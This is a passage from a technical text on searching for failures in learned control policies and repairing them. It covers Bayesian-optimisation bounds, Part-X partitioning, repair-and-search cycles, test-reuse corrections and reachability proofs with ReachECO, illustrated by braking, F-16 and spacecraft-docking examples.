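Here γ is the most information that measurements from any n runs could provide. The lowest robustness found is at least as close to the true minimum as the average is. If the bound has fallen to 0.5 metres and every run has passed by more than 0.5 metres, no failure exists, provided the norm bound is right.

Suppose there is one margin with a norm bound of 2, the noise is 0.1 metres, δ is 5% and γ is 35. The average regret is then guaranteed to be below 0.5 metres only after about 4,900 runs. This guarantee covers the worst case, and the lower confidence limit may become positive much sooner, so testers should check that limit directly.

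More parameters make such guarantees weaker. Srinivas and colleagues note that bounds based on a Lipschitz constant alone weaken quickly as parameters are added. At the rate they quote, halving the average regret takes 16 times as many runs with two parameters and 256 times as many with six. With a very smooth kernel, it takes about four times as many, apart from a logarithmic factor that grows with the number of parameters.

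Searches can converge much faster in a deterministic simulator. In *Exponential Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Bandits with Deterministic Observations*, de Freitas, Smola and Zoghi (2012) prove that regret falls almost exponentially in this setting, under regularity assumptions. The speed depends on the function's shape near its best point, which testers of a repaired policy don't know.

### Why 200 runs of expected improvement are not a certificate

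Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta limited each search of a repaired policy to 200 runs, guided by expected improvement. Such a search stops when it reaches that limit, regardless of what the model predicts for the remaining scenarios.

Stopping when the expected improvement becomes very small would not solve this, because expected improvement is an average, and a small chance of a serious failure barely changes it. Suppose the lowest robustness so far is 0.3 metres, and the model predicts 1.5 metres for an untested scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The expected improvement is only about 5 millimetres. But with a multiplier of 3, the lower limit is 1.5 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.3 metres, so the model's prediction does not rule out a failure.

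The search may also never find the lowest point. Bull proves this for a common set-up in which the software estimates the model's overall variance from the data. The usual estimate divides a bounded quantity by the number of runs, so as runs accumulate, the estimated variance can shrink towards zero even in places that no run has reached, and the search stops exploring them. For any kernel of limited smoothness, Bull constructs smooth functions on which the search almost certainly never gets within a fixed distance of the minimum. These functions are flat over some intervals, which has probability zero under the model but which Bull considers reasonable for a function in practice.

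Bull proposes leaving out the division by the number of runs. Choosing a small share of scenarios at random, such as 1% or 10%, also improves the worst-case speed. With a fixed kernel, expected improvement converges, but its guaranteed speed falls as parameters are added. For most kernels, halving the guaranteed error takes about four times as many runs with two parameters and 64 times as many with six. These results assume noise-free measurements. *On the convergence rate of noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (2025) states that important questions about convergence remain open.

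The 200 runs can still contribute to a certificate. Testers can fit a model to these runs, using a stated kernel and norm bound, and calculate the model's lower limit over the whole search space. If the limit is negative anywhere, they can run the scenario where it is lowest and repeat the process until the limit is positive everywhere or a run fails.

### Dividing the search space with Part-X

A single model fits badly if robustness changes slowly in one part of the search space and abruptly in another. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, divide the space into regions and fit a separate Gaussian process to each. Their method works as follows:

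1. Split every undecided region in half along a randomly chosen parameter.
2. Make sure that each new region contains a minimum number of runs, then add more using expected improvement.
3. Fit a model to each region and estimate its lowest lower limit and highest upper limit.
4. Label the region safe if the lowest lower limit is above zero, and failing if the highest upper limit is below zero. Otherwise, leave it undecided.
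5. Spend some further runs on labelled regions, mostly where the models give failure a high probability, and withdraw a label if the new results contradict it.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out or every region has a label or is too small to split.

The method then estimates the failing volume, which is the share of the search space where the policy fails. This equals the failure probability if every scenario is equally likely. Part-X can also analyse runs from another search without adding new ones, so testers could apply it to the results of an earlier Bayesian optimisation.

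Pedrielli and colleagues allow robustness to jump, as long as the space can be divided into regions within which it is smooth. They also assume that robustness is bounded, that the settings of each model are known, and that the initial runs produce a model that predicts held-out results well. In practice, the software has to estimate the settings, so unseen spikes are again a problem.

They prove a bound on the volume that receives the wrong label, but it is too weak to be useful with few runs. For one region with n runs, the bound on the error rate is

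(ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1)/n,

where α is the accepted chance of error and p is a probability taken from the model. Even in the best case, p = 1, a region with 20 runs and α = 5% gets a bound of 50%. The bound for several regions multiplies their chances of being right, so for ten such regions it guarantees a correct result with a probability of only 0.1%. With 500 runs in each, that rises to at most 72%. Several steps of the proof also take it for granted that the mislabelled volume is already small.

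The experiments give a better idea of how well Part-X works. On three standard test functions with two parameters, it used 5,000 runs per search and produced these average results:

| Function | Failing share, by random sampling | Part-X estimate | Share labelled failing or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock | 40.7% | 40.7% | 47.5% |
| Goldstein–Price | 7.6% | 7.6% | 29.4% |
| Himmelblau | 17.0% | 17.7% | 32.0% |

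The estimates are close to the values from random sampling. The last column shows how much they depend on the models. On the Goldstein–Price function, the failing and undecided regions together cover almost four times the area that actually fails. All three functions fail over large areas, so they don't test whether Part-X can find a small failing region.

### An F-16 that fails only in rare scenarios

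Pedrielli and colleagues also tested a simulated F-16 fighter equipped with a system that automatically pulls it up before it hits the ground. The search varied the initial roll, pitch and yaw, and a run failed if the aircraft hit the ground within 15 seconds. Failures were rarer when the aircraft started higher. At each starting altitude, they ran 50 Part-X searches of up to 5,000 runs and compared them with 50 random searches. The random searches apparently used 250,000 runs each, since their reported failure rates don't fit a smaller number of runs.

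| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X searches that found a failure | Random searches that found a failure | Failing volume estimated by Part-X, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 687 |
| 2,338.0 | 35 | 15 | 4.9 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 2,338.6 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Part-X found rare failures more often than random sampling did, with far fewer runs. But at 2,338.4 feet, where failures existed, 46 of its 50 searches found none, so testers who ran only one search would probably have missed them.

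The estimated failing volume does not show whether failures exist either. It is almost the same at 2,338.4 feet, where the aircraft can crash, as at 2,338.5 feet, where no search found a crash. Its confidence interval includes zero at every altitude between 2,338.0 and 2,350 feet. Pedrielli and colleagues let the test engineer decide whether to accept the remaining probability or continue sampling in the most suspicious regions.

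Comparing the altitudes gives a clearer answer than any single search. In the worst run from 2,300 feet, the aircraft ended 38.46 feet below ground level, so it lost 2,338.46 feet. The worst runs from the other altitudes lost almost exactly the same height. If no scenario causes a larger loss, the aircraft is safe from 2,338.5 feet, but only by about half an inch. Testers of a repaired policy can similarly make the task gradually harder until the policy fails. If failures appear only after a large change, the original result probably had a comfortable margin.

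*Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) also divides the search space into safe, failing and unknown regions. It uses conformal inference, which sets the width of a model's prediction intervals from its errors on held-out runs. The case studies use 95% intervals, which should contain the result of a new random scenario 95% of the time. This coverage rate holds even if the model is wrong, but it applies only to random scenarios, so a region labelled safe could still contain a small failing patch.

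### Coverage of states and neurons

Coverage metrics record how much of a system the tests have exercised. State coverage divides the possible states into cells and measures the share of cells that at least one run has entered. Neuron coverage measures the share of a network's units that at least one run has activated.

Neither measure shows that the policy is safe even in the cases it counts as covered. Suppose one unit in the braking network is active at high closing speeds and another at short gaps, and the policy fails only when both are active. One test starts fast with a long gap and slows down before the gap becomes short. Another starts slowly with a short gap. Together the tests activate both units and reach 100% neuron coverage, but neither tests a fast car at a short distance. Counting pairs of active units would show that this combination was not tested, but a network with 1,000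 units has about 500,000 pairs, and a failure may need three or more units to be active at once.

The F-16 results show that high coverage of the starting states does not predict whether a search will find a failure. Dividing each of the three angles into 20 intervals gives 8,000 cells. A random search with 250,000 runs puts an average of about 31 in each cell, so it almost certainly reaches all of them. Yet every random search found a failure at 2,300 feet and none did at 2,338.4 feet, where the failing region was much smaller than a cell. Pedrielli and colleagues point out that even when a search is designed to increase coverage, it is unclear what testers can conclude if it finds no failures.

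Low coverage is more informative, because it shows which places no test has reached. After a repair, testers can compare the cells the new policy enters with those the old policy entered. If the repaired drone flies at 36 metres and nearly all the earlier tests took place below 15, those tests provide little evidence about the new flights. Testers can direct the next runs to around that height.

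## Repeating repair and search until a stopping rule is met

When a search of the repaired policy finds a counterexample, the developers repair the policy again. The work then becomes a cycle:

1. Search the current policy and add every counterexample to the regression suite.
2. Repair the policy, using all the counterexamples in the suite.
3. Replay the suite, including the past successes. If anything fails, go back to step 2.
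4. Search the new policy with the full budget. If the search finds a counterexample, add it to the suite and go back to step 2.
5. If the search finds nothing, run the final random tests.

Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, repeatedly searched for unsafe runs and repaired policies for tasks such as stacking blocks and driving a delivery truck. Each policy adds up the outputs of 20 decision trees. For every unsafe run, the researchers identified the action after which no policy could have guaranteed safety. Each repair then changed the policy as little as possible while ruling out every such action found so far. The longest cycle took 22 rounds, on a logistics task called Beluga, where the original policy could fail from every starting state. After the cycle had ruled out 2,574 bad actions, a verifier proved the repaired policy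 safe.

### How the cycle can go wrong

The cycle can stall if each repair fixes only the recorded points. Cascioli and colleagues also tried blocking each bad action only in the exact state where they found it. With the same 2,574 actions blocked this way, the Beluga policy could still fail from every starting state.

A scenario that no policy could pass will also stall the cycle. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, guard against this by running a second, independently trained policy on each failed scenario. They count the failure only if the second policy completes the task. This may discard some real failures, because both policies can fail a solvable scenario.

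Repairs can alternate between two failures, with each repair fixing one and bringing back the other. Suppose the braking command is 0.5 × closing speed + c, and the developers change only the constant c. In one scenario, the closing speed is 0.9 and the command must be at least 0.7, so c must be at least 0.25. In another, the closing speed is 0.3 and a second requirement limits the command to at most 0.2, so c must be at most 0.05. Developers who train only on the latest failure will raise c, lower it and raise it again. If they train on both failures, they will find that no value of c works and that they also need to change the weight on speed. Setting the command to the closing speed minus 0.15 meets both requirements.

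*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about an agent that repairs small logical programs. Stored counterexamples let the agent skip candidate programs that would fail on them. But the agent can still produce only the programs that its permitted edits allow, so if none of those programs is correct, more counterexamples will not help.

A policy can also become safe by no longer doing its task, as when a car avoids hitting the car ahead by never moving off. In one of Cascioli and colleagues' block-stacking tasks, the cycle cut the share of starting states from which the policy could fail from 1.3% to zero. But the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 91.8% to 37.3%, because the repaired policy went round in circles. They describe block stacking as the only exception to safety improving without a loss of performance, but in their results the share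 of runs that reached the goal also fell in a truck task on icy roads, from 17.2% to 13.8%.

### When the cycle must end

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, ask whether the cycle is certain to end. They treat it as a robust optimisation problem, in which a constraint must hold for every case in a set. The aim is to find weights θ that

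minimise J(θ), subject to robustness(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every input x.

J is the quantity that the repair minimizes, such as the error on the training data or the distance from the old weights. Because there are infinitely many inputs, the cycle solves a series of easier problems, each of which enforces the requirement only at the counterexamples found so far. After each repair, the search finds the input with the lowest robustness and adds it to the list. If the cycle ends, its result also solves the full problem, since dropping constraints can never raise the minimum of J.

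| Model | Inputs and requirement | Must the cycle end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Bounded region with flat sides, linear requirement | Yes |
| Linear classifier or single ReLU neuron | A fixed range for each input, linear requirement | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Not always |

The proof for linear models uses the fact that a linear function over a region with flat sides always has its lowest value at a corner. If every repair succeeds, then once a corner is on the list, every later model passes there. A square has four corners, so the fifth search at the latest finds no failure. A single neuron also has a worst input at a corner, because increasing any one input can only raise or only lower the output.

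These results concern requirements on a single output. Even when the policy is linear, robustness over a whole run is usually not linear in the starting state, so the guarantee for linear models may not apply to a linear controller.

Boetius and colleagues' simplest example of an endless cycle is a network with one adjustable weight, θ, and two outputs:

max(0, −θ) and max(0, θ − x).

The outputs must add up to at least 1 for every number x, and the cost is the first output. At θ = 0, the network fails at x = 0. Setting θ to 1 fixes this with a cost of 0, but the network then fails at x = 1. The next repair sets θ to 2, and the cycle continues forever. Setting θ to −1 would meet the requirement for every x, but with a cost of 1, so the cycle never reaches it and moves further away each round.

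The example works only because x can grow without limit, whereas gaps and speeds have limits. Boetius and colleagues could not settle whether the cycle must end for neural networks with bounded inputs. The corner argument fails for these networks because their worst input can lie anywhere in the region and can move after each repair.

More can be proved when the number of possible states or changes is finite. For example, Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO always terminates. Cascioli and colleagues prove that, with unlimited time and memory, their cycle ends with a safe policy if there are finitely many states and safety is achievable from every starting state. If safety is not achievable from some starting state, the verifier can keep returning a failure that no action could have prevented, which leaves the repair nothing to change. This happened in another icy-road task, so Cascioli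 and colleagues stopped the cycle at that point.

### Searching for the worst failure or for any failure

Most verifiers stop at the first failure they find, which may not be the worst. Boetius and colleagues show that repair and search can then repeat forever, even for a linear model with bounded inputs. Their model outputs θ − x, with x between 0 and 1. Repair looks for the smallest θ, in absolute value, that keeps the output from being negative, so the right answer is θ = 1. A search for the worst failure returns x = 1, and a single repair is enough. But a search that accepts any failure could return x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, always below 1/2. Each repair raises θ only as far as the latest failure, so θ also stays below 1/2 and never reaches 1.

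Developers can avoid this particular problem by requiring a margin at each counterexample. If every repair must achieve a robustness of at least 0.05, θ rises by more than 0.05 in each round and passes 1 within 20 repairs.

In practice, searching for any failure worked better than searching for the worst one. Boetius and colleagues repaired 34 networks that give steering advice to avoid other aircraft, and a digit classifier against 50 sets of requirements, with a limit of three hours per repair. Every repair succeeded when the search could return any failure. When it had to find the worst failure, about 82% of the aircraft repairs and 96% of the digit repairs succeeded, and the rest ran out of time. Finding the worst failure often reduced the number of rounds, but each search took longer. On two sets of smaller networks, both approaches had the same success rate. Some of those repairs failed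 because the repair step could not remove a counterexample. No cycle ran for an unusually large number of rounds.

Boetius and colleagues also tried a quick search that follows the network's gradient, and called the verifier only when that search found nothing. This was the fastest approach in 70% of the digit repairs. On the aircraft networks, the quick search generally found no counterexamples, although every network had some. Testers can therefore use a quick search in early rounds, but they should not stop the cycle just because it finds nothing.

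One of the repaired aircraft networks met its safety requirement but gave the same advice as the original on only 14.5% of a large grid of inputs. Repairing the same network with a different searcher kept 99.5% of the advice. The 14.5% figure could be a misprint, since the average change in the network's scores was almost the same in both repairs. But small changes in scores can alter advice, so developers would need to check such a network before accepting it.

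### Repairing a safety critic along with the policy

Repairing a controller is harder than repairing a classifier because a failure may depend on a hundred successive actions. A safety critic is a second network that estimates how safe the rest of a run will be after a given action. Developers can use its estimate to adjust the policy without tracing the effect of each weight through the whole simulation.

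The critic can be wrong, especially about actions that the old policy rarely took. Boetius and Leue therefore repair the policy and the critic together in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024), using gradient-based optimisation with safety constraints.

When repairs involve correcting the critic, the cycle can also run forever because the policy keeps reverting to earlier behaviour. Suppose the critic predicts a robustness of 0.5 metres for a braking command of 0.6, but the run's actual robustness is −1 metre. The developers correct the critic, and the policy changes to a command of 0.8. If they then train the critic only on runs of the new policy, its estimate for 0.6 can drift back above zero, and the next repair may return to that command. Keeping the failed run in the critic's training data helps to prevent this.

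Boetius and Leue report no experiments, so it is unclear how often their method succeeds or how many rounds it needs. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) also repairs a policy together with a second network, in this case a barrier certificate, a function that proves the system cannot cross from safe states into unsafe ones. The method first changes only the certificate's last layer. If some conditions are still violated, it adjusts the policy too, and as a last resort it retrains both networks for the affected region.

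### How repeated attempts let a bad policy pass

Even if every repair fails to improve the policy, one version may eventually pass the final random tests by luck. A policy that fails in 1% of scenarios has a 0.99²⁹⁹, or 5%, chance of passing 299 random tests. Suppose developers produce ten such policies in succession, and testers draw a new sample for each. The chance that at least one passes is

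1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ = 40%.

The testers would then report 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, although none of the ten policies met that standard.

To correct for this, testers can decide in advance how many final samples they will allow and divide the permitted error among them. For five samples and an overall error of 5%, each sample gets 1%. A policy must then pass 459 tests, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 1%. The chance that at least one of five bad policies passes is at most the sum of their separate chances, so it is no more than 5%.

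The last column of the table shows how often a much better policy, which fails in only 0.1% of scenarios, would pass one sample.

| Final samples allowed | Permitted error for each | Tests in each, all of which must pass | Chance that the better policy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 299 | 74% |
| 5 | 1% | 459 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 528 | 59% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 597 | 55% |

Five rounds could therefore take 2,295 tests instead of 1,495, and each round is more likely to reject a good policy. Only final samples count towards the limit, so the testers don't use one up if the replay or the guided search finds a failure first.

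Testers who cannot predict the number of rounds can halve the permitted error with each new sample. The first sample gets 2.5%, the second 1.25% and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. The first sample needs 368 tests, and each later one needs about 69 more than the one before.

### Why a held-out set wears out

Reusing a held-out set takes less simulation than drawing new scenarios for every round, but the set becomes less informative as its results influence the repairs. A policy that fails in 1% of scenarios will fail in about three of 299 held-out ones. Developers who see those three failures can patch the policy for exactly those scenarios and get a perfect score, while its overall failure rate stays close to 1%.

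The damage depends on how much the developers learn. If testers tell them only "pass" or "fail" and stop at the first pass, every earlier answer is "fail", which contains nothing that could steer a repair towards the held-out scenarios. Testers can reuse the set for a planned number of attempts, as long as they divide the permitted error in the same way. For three attempts, the set needs 408 scenarios.

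Reporting a score reveals more. If each score can take ten values, the developers could respond with ten different second policies and a hundred different third ones. Including the first policy, that makes 111 possible policies. To allow for all of them, testers would need to divide the 5% by 111, which requires 767 scenarios. With five attempts, there are 11,111 possible policies, and testers would need 1,225 scenarios. If developers see the failed scenarios, the number of possible repairs is so large that testers should replace the whole set.

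Kang and colleagues set aside 1,000 random scenarios to test each repaired agent and count its new failures. These scenarios are suitable for comparing repairs. But if developers used the results to choose the best of several repaired agents, the chosen agent's score would probably be too favourable, and they would need new scenarios to estimate its failure rate.

### A stopping rule

In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, Ji and Filieri (2023) work with an agent that is still learning. They retrain it in small simulations built from counterexamples and stop when its rate of safety violations is acceptable. On average, their agents had 40.3% fewer violations during exploration than agents trained with standard algorithms. A limit on the overall rate is not enough for a repaired policy, because the policy can meet the limit and still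 have new failures.

A fuller rule for the braking controller might look like this. The thresholds are illustrative, and testers should set them before the first round.

| Check | Condition for stopping |
|---|---|
| Old failures | Every recorded counterexample and every nearby copy passes |
| New failures | No past success in the suite fails, and every planned search uses its full budget without finding a failure |
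| Task performance | The average journey takes at most 2% longer than with the original policy |
| Final random tests | All 459 new scenarios pass, with at most five such samples allowed |

The same version of the policy must meet all four conditions. Littlewood and Wright point out that allowing no known failures is common for safety-critical software.

Testers should compare each repaired policy's performance with the original policy's, because small losses add up. If each of five repairs makes journeys 2% longer, the final policy's journeys are about 10% longer than the original's.

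The final tests are necessary even after a search finds no failures. In one of Cascioli and colleagues' truck tasks, the cycle without a verifier stopped when the policy could still fail from 29.3% of a separate set of starting states. With the verifier, the cycle continued and reduced that share to zero.

A real braking system would need a failure rate much lower than 1%. To show a rate below 0.01%, each of the same five samples would need 46,050 passing tests.

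### When to abandon repair

Testers should also decide in advance when to give up. For the braking controller, they might abandon the current type of repair if any of the following happens:

- Three rounds in a row find as many counterexamples as the round before, with the same searches and budgets.
- A failure that an earlier round fixed comes back twice.
- No permitted change passes the whole suite without making journeys more than 2% longer.
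- The policy fails all five final samples.

A falling number of counterexamples is a reason to continue only if the searches stay equally strong. Some repaired versions of KataGo, for example, looked hard to beat because their adversaries had trained for less time.

If the permitted changes are too limited, developers can allow larger ones, such as retraining the whole network instead of one layer. They can also train a new policy with a different design, add a backup controller, or restrict the policy to conditions in which it has not failed. Restricting the policy changes the search space, so testers would need to record the restriction and rerun all the checks within the new bounds.

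Switching to a new policy should not reset the count of final samples. If testers allowed five more samples, and a policy that fails in 1% of scenarios had a 1% chance of passing each one, the chance of accepting such a policy could rise to almost 10%.

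## Proving the repaired policy safe and comparing proof with search

A policy can meet every condition of a stopping rule and still fail in a scenario that nobody ran. Formal verification covers all the scenarios in a set. For a policy that controls a physical system, the usual method is reachability analysis, which calculates with sets of states instead of single states. It requires the policy's weights and the system's equations of motion but, unlike a Gaussian-process certificate, no assumption about how smoothly robustness varies.

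### Following a set of states through a run

Reachability analysis repeats the steps of a simulation with ranges in place of numbers:

1. Enclose the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box that gives a range for each variable.
2. Calculate a range that contains every action the policy could take from a state in the box.
3. Apply the equations of motion to get a new box that contains every state the system could reach by the next action.
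4. Check whether the system could enter an unsafe state at any moment on the way there.
5. Continue from the new box until the time horizon.

The calculations overestimate the size of the boxes, so each box contains every state the system can reach at that step, and possibly some it can't. If no box touches an unsafe state, the policy is safe from every starting state in the first box over the steps calculated. The proof extends to unlimited time if the states enclosed at one step all lie inside those enclosed at the step before, because later steps then can't reach any states outside them.

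### Why a safe policy can fail the check

Boxes that are too large can cause false alarms. Suppose a car starts 25 metres behind another and closes the gap at 10 to 12 metres per second. Once a second, its policy sets the braking, in metres per second squared, to half the closing speed, so the closing speed halves every second. The gap must stay above 2 metres.

In the first second, the braking lies between 5 and 6. A simple box calculation ignores the link between speed and braking, so it includes combinations that never occur. The slowest car could brake at 6 and slow to 4 metres per second, and the fastest could brake at 5 and slow to 7.

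| Seconds | True closing speeds | Speeds in the box | Smallest true gap | Smallest gap in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 12 | 10 to 12 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 5 to 6 | 4 to 7 | 16 | 15.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 0.5 to 5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 to 1.5 | −2 to 4.75 | 9.3 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.63 to 0.75 | −4.4 to 5.75 | 8.1 | −0.6 |

Each second, the true range of speeds halves, while the range in the box grows by half. After four seconds the box includes states where the cars collide, although in real runs the cars never get closer than 7 metres.

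Verifiers can reduce this growth by using shapes that record how the variables depend on each other, or by splitting the starting set into smaller boxes and analysing each one. Splitting can take a lot of computation. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for tools that verify learned controllers. In one task, a robot must drive around an obstacle. A tool called CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces to verify an ordinary controller, but only 25 to verify one trained on sets of states. Another tool, CORA, took 412 seconds for the first controller and 2.3 seconds for the second. Developers who want to prove a repaired policy safe could therefore retrain it in a way that makes it easier to verify.

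No method can remove false alarms altogether, because for sufficiently general systems no algorithm can calculate the exact set of reachable states.

### When search and proof disagree

| Search | Proof | What the testers know | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a failure | Fails | The policy is unsafe | Repair it |
| Finds a failure | Succeeds | One of the results is wrong, or they concern different systems | Compare the models, requirements, starting sets and network files |
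| Finds nothing | Succeeds | The policy is safe in the verified model, from the verified starting states | Check the model and the deployed software |
| Finds nothing | Fails | The policy may be safe or unsafe | Investigate the alarm |

The outcome in the last row is common, and the alarm may reflect a weakness of the tool. In the 2026 competition, CORA proved in 33 seconds that a small drone's controller reaches its target height and stays there. JuliaReach, a third tool, could not prove it with the settings its developers chose. For a double-pendulum controller, CORA failed, while JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach both found a proof.

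Testers can trace the alarm back to the starting box that produced it and run many simulations from there. If any run fails, the alarm is real. If every run passes, they can split the box, use shorter time steps or try another verifier. They can also try to prove the policy safe for a smaller set of starting states. JuliaReach could not verify a spacecraft-docking controller for the full range of starting speeds, but it succeeded when its developers halved the range. Testers would then list the remaining starting states as unproven, like the 963 regions of the underwater vehicle, and test them by random sampling.

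Another option is to change the policy until the proof succeeds.

### How ReachECO turns a failed proof into a repair

Kresse and colleagues designed ReachECO to do this automatically. It works on policies that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. Their own policies are networks of small lookup tables that sort each measurement into intervals, which produces the cells. When a box lies inside a single cell, the verifier knows the action exactly, so the network adds nothing to the growth of the boxes.

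ReachECO runs the analysis forward until a box touches an unsafe state or one already identified as lost, meaning that no allowed action can prevent a later violation. It then tries other actions in that box. If none is safe, it goes back one step and looks for an action that leaves a safe next action in every box the system could reach. It keeps going back, looking one step further ahead each time.

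Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 20 metres per second, with maximum braking of 8 metres per second squared. If its policy coasts, the cars collide after 1.5 seconds. Full braking needs 25 metres, so it must begin by the control step at 0.2 seconds, when 26 metres remain. ReachECO may not find this step on its first search, because each search checks only up to the step where the violation appeared, and braking at 1.4 seconds delays the collision just past that point. The forward analysis then finds the delayed collision, and ReachECO has to go back to an earlier step.

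ReachECO can shorten this process by learning which boxes are lost. If every allowed action from a box leads entirely into lost states, ReachECO marks the box as lost too, and later analyses stop as soon as they reach that box.

Repairs for different failures can conflict because each cell has only one action. For example, braking at 60% or 80% in a cell might prevent one collision, while preventing another requires 80% or 100% in the same cell. A method that chose 60% after the first failure and kept it could not fix the second failure in that cell. ReachECO keeps every safe option it has found and uses a constraint solver to choose one action per cell that satisfies all the constraints. It looks for a solution close to the original policy. If no solution exists, it goes back another step for some of the conflicting failures, where changing the action in a different cell may resolve the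 conflict.

The result is a list of cells and corrections. A small extra circuit detects when the state is in a listed cell and adds the stored correction to the policy's output. It adds exactly zero everywhere else, whereas REASSURE's patches fade out over a narrow strip around the repaired region. ReachECO then repeats the forward analysis from the earliest step that the change could have affected.

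### What the three theorems assume

The soundness theorem guarantees that if ReachECO returns a policy as certified, no run of that policy from the starting set enters an unsafe state within the verified horizon. This guarantee depends on the boxes containing every reachable state. In tasks with a goal, a run counts as finished once it reaches the goal, so the theorem doesn't cover what the system does afterwards.

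The termination theorem requires a finite number of cells, actions and time steps, so only finitely many policies exist. Each new constraint rules out the policy that has just failed. The theorem also assumes that the constraint solver finds a solution whenever there is one, which a solver with a time limit may not do.

By the completeness theorem, ReachECO is guaranteed to return a provably safe policy if it tries every possible action and some policy on the same cells would pass the box analysis. A policy that is safe but would set off a false alarm doesn't meet this second condition. Kresse and colleagues describe trying every action as "largely aspirational", and in their experiments ReachECO chose from a short list. In that case a weaker version of the theorem applies, which requires the list to include the actions of a provably safe policy.

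### Results for cruise control

The cruise-control task is the car-following task described earlier, in which the car ahead drives at constant speed. The starting set covered about 96% of the states from which a collision was still avoidable, with gaps of up to 100 metres. Before repair, the five lookup-table policies crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. ReachECO made all five provably safe for unlimited time, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

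The table compares ReachECO with other repairs. Some methods received the exact set of lost states in advance. The average change is on a command scale from −1 to 1. The times for the two repairs without a proof exclude verification.

| Repair | Lost states given? | Proved safe? | Time (seconds) | States with a changed output | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 | 8.2% | 0.036 |
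| Retraining, lookup-table network | Yes | Yes | 25 | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Retraining, ReLU network | Yes | Yes | 1,760 | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE, ReLU network | Yes | Verifier could not read the patched network | 88 | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO, full braking only | No | Yes | 19 | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| STLGym, ReLU network | No | No | 47 | 41.4% | 0.151 |

STLGym continues training the policy with robustness as the reward. Kresse and colleagues did not try to prove the resulting policy safe, because every version they saved during training still crashed in some runs that started close to the lost states.

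ReachECO changed behaviour in fewer states than retraining did, but its average change was the same as that of the retrained ReLU networks. These results only partly support Kresse and colleagues' conclusion that ReachECO changed behaviour less. The comparison between network types is also uneven, because the ReLU network that REASSURE started from was already safer than most of the lookup-table policies.

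The version of ReachECO without the lost states still relied on useful prior knowledge, because it considered only full braking as a correction. With a general list of 11 actions, the search became too large for gaps of up to 100 metres. For gaps of up to 30 metres, it took 163 seconds without learning any lost states, 29 seconds when it learned them during the search and 3 seconds when it was given them all at the start. Developers who can work out which states are lost should therefore supply them to the repair method.

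### Results for spacecraft docking

In the docking task, a spacecraft must approach another without exceeding a speed limit that falls as it gets closer, from about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.2 at the dock. The analysis had to follow the boxes for more than 850 one-second steps. ReachECO ended with a safety proof for all three policies.

| Policy | Unsafe runs from the verified region, before repair | Unsafe runs from a circle 130 metres out, before repair | Cells changed | Time for repair and proof |
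|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 5 | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 0% | 4.4% | 0 | 23 minutes |
| 3 | 24.1% | 4.0% | 3,309 | 65 minutes |

Even the 3,309 cells are less than 0.001% of the total. As a baseline, Kresse and colleagues considered a simpler patch that corrects every safe cell from which the next step could break the speed limit, whether or not any run reaches that cell. They estimated that this patch would need 87,000 to 120,000 extra lookup tables, compared with at most 6,400 for ReachECO.

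The second policy passed verification unchanged, but it breaks the speed limit in 4.4% of runs from the wider circle. The proof still holds because those runs start outside the verified region. Calling the policy "proved safe" without stating the starting set would mislead readers.

### The car that passed 1,000 runs

The obstacle-avoiding car mentioned earlier is the clearest example of search and proof giving different results, because its policy passed 1,000 random runs but failed verification. ReachECO took 42 seconds to find a repair that changed 39 of the policy's 40,000 cells, and the repaired policy passed verification.

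The original car may already have been safe, even though the repair succeeded. By the binomial formula, 1,000 clean runs are compatible with any failure rate from zero to about 0.3%. The sampled runs almost never visited some of the changed cells, so the alarm there could have been real or false.

The earlier braking example shows how a repair can remove a false alarm. Suppose the repaired policy brakes at exactly 6 metres per second squared during the first second and follows its old rule afterwards. The first box is then narrower, and the smallest gap it allows after four seconds rises from −0.6 to 3.5 metres. A four-second proof now succeeds, although the original policy was also safe.

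To find out whether the original car could fail, testers would need an actual run that hits an obstacle, or a tighter analysis that proves the original policy safe. If the new policy still does its job, they may not need to know, because a proof is worth changing 39 cells. The answer matters more when they count fixed failures, because this repair may have fixed none.

### Reusing an old proof after the network changes

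Every repair invalidates the previous proof, and proving the policy safe from scratch can be slow. Incremental verification reuses parts of the old proof to find a new one faster.

Many verifiers for single networks use branch and bound. A ReLU unit behaves differently for positive and negative inputs. When its input could be either, the verifier replaces the unit with looser straight-line limits and calculates a bound on the network's output. If the bound is too weak to prove the requirement, the verifier picks a unit and treats its positive and negative inputs as separate cases. It keeps splitting until the bound is strong enough in every case, which produces a tree of cases.

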